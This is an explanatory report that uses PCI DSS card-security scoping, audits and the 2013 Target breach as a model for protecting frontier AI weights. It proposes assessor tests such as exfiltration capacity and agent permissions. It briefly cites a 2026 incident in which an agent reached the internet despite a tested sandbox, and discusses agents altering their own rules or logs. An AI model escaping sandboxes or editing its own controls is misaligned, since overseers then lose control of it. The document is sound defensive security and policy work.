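PCI DSS can't stop every misuse of valid access either. Segmentation doesn't stop a refund clerk at the bookshop chain from looking up card numbers with her own password and selling them, because her job gives her access to them. The chain has to limit how many numbers she can see, mask most of the digits on her screen and detect when she looks up customers who never asked for a refund. These controls carry over well to an AI developer's employees but are harder to apply to its hosting company.

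The comparison between card data and model weights fails for customers. A shopper's receipt usually shows only the last four digits of her card number, so a thief who collected every receipt a chain had ever printed couldn't use them to rebuild its card database. The chain can hide the other digits because the shopper doesn't need them. An AI developer can't withhold the answers its customers pay for, and a customer can use those answers as examples to train another model.

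## Testing and certifying the boundary

The hypothetical company has moved most of its machines outside the boundary and limited what staff, AI agents and customers can do across it, but it has not yet shown that the boundary works. The card industry faced the same problem, and it now requires companies to test their boundaries and larger companies to prove to an outsider that those boundaries work.

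### Who checks the scope, and how often

Under PCI DSS, the company confirms its own scope, a tester tries to break through the barriers, and an assessor reviews the results. Version 4.0.1 sets these minimum intervals:

| Check | Merchants | Service providers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the scope | Every 12 months and after a significant change (12.5.2) | Every 6 months and after a significant change (12.5.2.1) |
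| Attack the segmentation controls | Every 12 months and after any change to them (11.4.5) | Every 6 months and after any change to them (11.4.6) |

Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies* notes that Requirement 12.5.2 applied immediately to version 4.0 assessments. Companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet many of the other new requirements. Strobes, a security company, says assessors fail companies over scope, timing and segmentation in particular.

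To test segmentation, the bookshop chain's tester might plug a laptop into the warehouse network and try to contact every machine in the CDE. She then repeats this from every other network the chain considers out of scope. If a card server answers, either the firewall has a gap or the chain has misclassified the network. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*, a service provider's tests must cover every segmentation method it uses. Testing the main firewall but not the access rules in a rented cloud would not be enough. The tester can be an employee, but not one who runs the barriers.

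A large merchant usually hires a Qualified Security Assessor, whom the PCI Security Standards Council has trained and approved. The assessor checks that the company has defined and documented its scope accurately and that its segmentation is adequate. Under the Council's guidance, assessors should question any scoping decision that isn't clear from the documents. Many small merchants only fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, so no outsider examines their network. Large merchants choose and pay their own assessors, who may hesitate to fail a valuable client.

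If a barrier breaks at a random moment and nobody notices until the next scheduled test, it will have been open for six months on average under the merchants' schedule and three months under the service providers'. The PCI Security Standards Council reduces this risk by requiring companies to monitor all traffic at the edge of the CDE and check critical files for unauthorized changes at least weekly. An AI developer would need to detect a break much faster, because the thief in the earlier example could, in the worst case, steal a terabyte of weights in a day.

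### Meeting a requirement in another way

A company that can't follow a PCI DSS requirement as written may be able to use a *compensating control*, a substitute that offsets the risk. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, the company must have a documented technical or business constraint. The substitute must also meet the intent and rigor of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defense.

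Suppose the bookshop has an old card server that can't run software for detecting changed files. The bookshop could put the server behind its own firewall, allow only a fixed list of programs to run, and have someone inspect the machine every day. The assessor has to review these compensating controls annually. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, a company can't use a compensating control to excuse a task it forgot, so an extra firewall this autumn wouldn't make up for a segmentation test the bookshop missed last spring.

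The *customized approach*, introduced in version 4.0, is for companies that could follow a requirement but prefer another method. Most requirements have a stated objective, and the company designs its own control to meet it. For example, Requirement 11.5.2 calls for a change-detection mechanism that compares critical files at least weekly. Its objective is that unauthorized staff can't modify critical files without triggering an alert. A company could instead run its servers from read-only storage and raise an alert at any attempt to write to it.

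A company that uses the customized approach must analyze the risk for each requirement it customizes, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*. The Council's 2026 *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* reserves the approach for companies with mature risk management. It also forbids assessors from assessing controls they helped to design or implement.

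An AI developer would probably rely heavily on both options, since its systems are unusual and change quickly. It could then accept a substitute that addresses only some of the risks the original control covered. Suppose its researchers write training code too fast for anyone to review, and the developer offers a stricter egress limit in place of code review. The limit might keep a malicious program from sending out the weights, but it wouldn't stop the program from leaking a decryption key or sabotaging the model. An assessor should reject the substitute unless the developer can show that other controls cover the remaining risks.

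### How thieves got into Target

The 2013 theft from Target began at a refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services. Fazio connected to Target's systems to bill electronically, submit contracts and manage projects, none of which required access to card data. Thieves stole Fazio's login details, apparently after infecting its computers through a malicious email.

A 2014 report by the staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, reconstructs what happened next:

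1. On 12 November 2013, the attackers entered Target's network.
2. In the second half of November, they tested their software on a small number of tills, then installed it on most of the others.
3. The software copied card data from each till's memory as customers paid, when the data was briefly unencrypted.
4. The attackers collected the data on servers inside Target's network and sent it to machines outside. Target's monitoring tools raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them.
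5. On 12 December, the US Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity involving its customers' cards. Target removed the software from most of its tills three days later.

No public account fully explains how the attackers got from the supplier systems to the tills. The Senate staff inferred that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems properly. In 2015, the journalist Brian Krebs described a confidential report by Verizon consultants whom Target had hired shortly after the breach. According to the report, once the consultants were inside the core network, they found no controls limiting their access to any system, including the tills. In one test, they took over a deli meat scale and used it to communicate with tills in another store. Target neither confirmed nor denied that the report was genuine.

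An independent assessor found the part of Target's network that handled card data compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before the attack. Target later reported this to investors, but added that the card networks' own investigator claimed that part was not compliant at the time of the breach. If a deli scale could reach the tills, the September assessment more likely covered too little of the network than that Target fell out of compliance in two months, though that is also possible.

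Target reported $292 million in expenses from the breach, of which insurance covered about $90 million. Bank trade associations estimated that replacing the cards had cost banks and credit unions more than $200 million. Even so, Target remained one of the largest retailers in the United States.

### Was the scoping idea at fault?

The available evidence suggests that Target's main failure was in how it applied segmentation. Under the Council's rules, a deli scale that can reach a till is in scope, and so is the supplier system if it provides a route to the tills. The segmentation test now required every year should have found the problem if run from either one.

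The tills show a limit of scoping. They were in scope under any reading of the rules, but the attackers stole the data there because a till has to handle readable card numbers. Scoping identifies which machines need the strongest protection but doesn't ensure that the protection works. The same limit applies to an inference server, which has to handle readable model weights.

A break-in from a system that the company had correctly placed out of scope and tested would be stronger evidence against the idea itself. OpenAI's July 2026 incident comes closest to this because the company had tested the sandbox, but it had also seen an agent on the internet weeks earlier.

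### Scanners that passed faulty shops

PCI DSS also requires companies to have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems for known flaws at least every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested how well these scans work. They built BuggyCart, an online shop with 35 flaws relevant to PCI DSS that they could switch on or off, and submitted it to six scanning services.

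None of the six fully followed the Council's scanning guidelines, and services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers also built their own lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real online shops. Eighty-six percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

A violation may be hard to exploit, so the 86 percent figure doesn't show that a thief could have stolen from all those shops. The experiment with the deliberately faulty shop is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what the services should have found. However, the experiment didn't test scoping. An external scan covers only internet-facing machines, so even a perfect one would have missed Target's deli scale.

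Scanning companies compete for merchants who mostly want a certificate, and a strict scanner creates work for its own customers. An AI developer choosing its own auditor would be similarly tempted to choose a lenient one. One remedy is to regularly plant known flaws and see which auditors find them, as Rahaman and colleagues did once.

### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon, which also assesses companies against PCI DSS, has reported how many met every requirement when an assessor checked them between annual certifications. The share fell from 55.4 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2019, then rose to 43.4 percent in 2020. These figures predate version 4.0 and cover only companies that had hired an assessor, so the rate for all merchants today could be quite different. But they show that many companies pass the annual assessment and then let something lapse.

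In 2015, Verizon also reported that in ten years of investigating breaches, it had never found a victim that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. If compliance made no difference and 40 percent of companies were compliant, the chance of finding no compliant company among even ten victims would be about 0.6 percent.

But the comparison is unfair, because an investigator who arrives after a theft knows that something went wrong and may spend weeks looking for it, while a routine assessor only samples the company's systems. Many companies that haven't been breached would probably fail the investigator's examination too. PCI DSS may therefore prevent many breaches, but Verizon's finding doesn't establish how many.

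RAND's 2025 study of US security regimes ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Mitch and colleagues compared seven regimes in fields such as nuclear power, health records and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They couldn't firmly conclude which approach produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. They could mostly compare how well the regimes got companies to comply, which is a limited measure of security because the standard itself may be too weak.

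### What RAND takes from the card industry

Mitch and colleagues see PCI DSS as evidence that an industry can write detailed rules for itself when its members handle similar data in similar ways. The card industry also takes advice from the banks, merchants and processors that must follow the rules, which makes these companies more likely to accept them. There are fewer frontier developers than merchants, so an auditor could know each one well.

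The lesson on verification is less encouraging. Mitch and colleagues, who cite the scanner study, found similar weaknesses elsewhere. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 while its caseload grew. Even honest companies can fail without independent checks, because they don't know what they have missed.

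One of RAND's proposals for AI is an industry consortium, roughly modeled on this experience. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rules and findings. A developer would go through these steps:

1. It registers its model and submits a self-assessment.
2. An accredited outside auditor checks its security.
3. A committee of the consortium decides whether to certify it, and a separate panel hears appeals.
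4. The consortium publishes the result and continues to monitor the developer.

A developer that fell short would have to correct the problem by a deadline or risk public suspension. Mitch and colleagues rate the consortium medium-low for both security and likely company compliance, and rate mandatory government standards high on both. The consortium does better on avoiding burdens for the industry, largely because developers would shape the requirements themselves. The ratings are the judgments of the researchers, who interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

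Mitch and colleagues also argue that industry regimes, including PCI DSS, ultimately depend on powers authorized by government. That fits the card industry less well than the electric grid, where in 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to impose penalties, because the card brands act mainly through contracts with banks. The difference matters for AI because a merchant can't take cards without a bank, while a developer can leave a voluntary consortium and keep operating as before.

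### Five checks on a weight environment

No published standard covers how a PCI-style assessor should test a weight environment. The checks below combine the card industry's methods with Thiergart and colleagues' rules on signed code and outgoing data.

| Check | What the assessor does | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Searches storage independently and compares the results with the company's list | Any usable copy or decryption key missing from the list |
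| Reachability | Attacks from a staff laptop with administrator rights | Any access to the weight environment beyond what a customer has |
| Outgoing capacity | Sends dummy data out by every route at once | More data leaves than the declared limit allows |
| Signed code | Tries to run unsigned, altered and outdated programs | Any of them runs, or one person can write and approve a program |
| Agent permissions | Takes over an agent's accounts and tools | The agent reaches anything unlisted, or can change its own rules or logs |

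A search for exact copies of known files will miss compressed models, because compression changes the file completely. To test the inventory more thoroughly, the assessor can trace every recorded read of the weight store to a listed copy or a record of its deletion. She can also plant a harmless, checkpoint-like file on the small-model cluster and see whether the company's own search finds it. OpenAI would have failed this check, because it found another checkpoint six days after locking down a model family's weights.

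In the laptop test, the assessor also gets an ordinary engineer's password, since a real attacker would probably steal one. The login service is allowed to respond to her requests, because the design permits logins. The company fails if she can use that service to get any further, or if code she submits from the laptop reaches the inference servers without review. It should also fail if she spends two weeks attacking the boundary and nobody notices.

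The assessor has to test outgoing capacity on the assumption that the attacker already controls the servers. Suppose the company declares a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, but the assessor gets 40 gigabytes out by also using the backup link and the management network. A terabyte of weights compressed tenfold would then take two and a half days to steal instead of ten. The dummy data the assessor sends should be random, because the network might compress a repetitive file and make the capacity look larger than it is. Even if the test confirms the declared limit, that limit may be too high, because ten days may not be enough time to catch a patient thief.

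The assessor should test outdated signed programs separately, because their signatures may still be valid even though their flaws are widely known. The assessor should also sample running programs and check how many other changes their reviewers approved on the same day.

Agents are the hardest to test because they can combine permissions in ways nobody planned. The assessor should take over several at once and look for ways to pass messages between them, including through services they share. She also has to repeat the test whenever an agent gets a new tool, which at some developers could be every week.

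The audit creates a risk because the assessor's report could serve as an attack plan for the weight environment, and a spy may find it easier to recruit the assessor than one of the company's engineers. The company should keep the report inside the boundary and publish only the result.

### Who could require the tests

The SL5 Standard adapts its physical rules from the US government's requirements for rooms that hold classified information. But Thiergart and colleagues have the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facilities, rather than an outside assessor. This makes sense for a draft that companies adopt voluntarily, but the person deciding works for a company that may lose months of work if they refuse accreditation.

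In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine weight security, but the reported terms don't set a level of protection to test against. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings.

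State legislation could go further, because a state can penalize a company that refuses an outside audit. Illinois Senate Bill 315 is part of the same movement toward such audits. Whether an audit protects the weights depends on the standard the auditor uses. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. An auditor who checked only whether developers had followed their own frameworks could fail a developer that narrowly missed ambitious commitments, yet pass one that had promised little.

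California's Assembly Bill 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. That would help with the problem the card industry's scanners revealed, but the bill wouldn't require any developer to have its weight environment tested.

The law also can't supply the necessary skills. An ordinary security firm could probably test a developer's defenses against criminals. Testing those defenses against a capable state requires people who can attack like one, and most of those people work for governments. In their proposal for mandatory standards, Mitch and colleagues suggest using testers from the National Security Agency or the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A developer might reasonably worry about showing its weaknesses to a government, particularly if the developer operates in several countries.

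Cloud companies could play a role similar to that of the merchant's bank. Most developers depend on rented accelerators as much as shops depend on card payments, so a cloud company could make an audit a condition of service. But the largest cloud companies invest in frontier developers or build competing models, which gives them reasons to be too lenient with the developers they invest in and too strict with their competitors.

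### Why the same error rate is harder to accept

The card industry can tolerate imperfect audits because it spreads the losses. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud at about $34 billion in 2023, or less than 7 cents per $100 spent. Banks and merchants can build that into their prices. If an assessor misses a flaw at one shop, thieves get its customers' card numbers, the banks cancel those cards, and the next assessment may catch the flaw.

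Suppose five developers each hold a model that a hostile state must not obtain, and that audits and defenses reduce each developer's risk of theft to 2 percent a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 40 percent. If the models are similarly capable, the state needs only one successful theft. Improving the victim's security afterwards doesn't get the weights back.

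Sampling also works less well against a determined attacker. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 machines has an open path to the weights. An assessor who examines 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. That is acceptable when she wants to know whether the company generally configures its machines well. But a state attacker can keep looking until it finds the open path, so the company has to check all 1,000 machines, and keep checking them.

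No audit can reduce the risk of weight theft to zero, so requiring certainty would rule out every frontier model. A developer can reasonably accept a higher risk for a model that mainly helps people write software than for one that could help build a biological weapon. The certificate should therefore name the model it covers and the kind of attacker the assessor tested against, and it should lapse when either the model or the boundary changes significantly.
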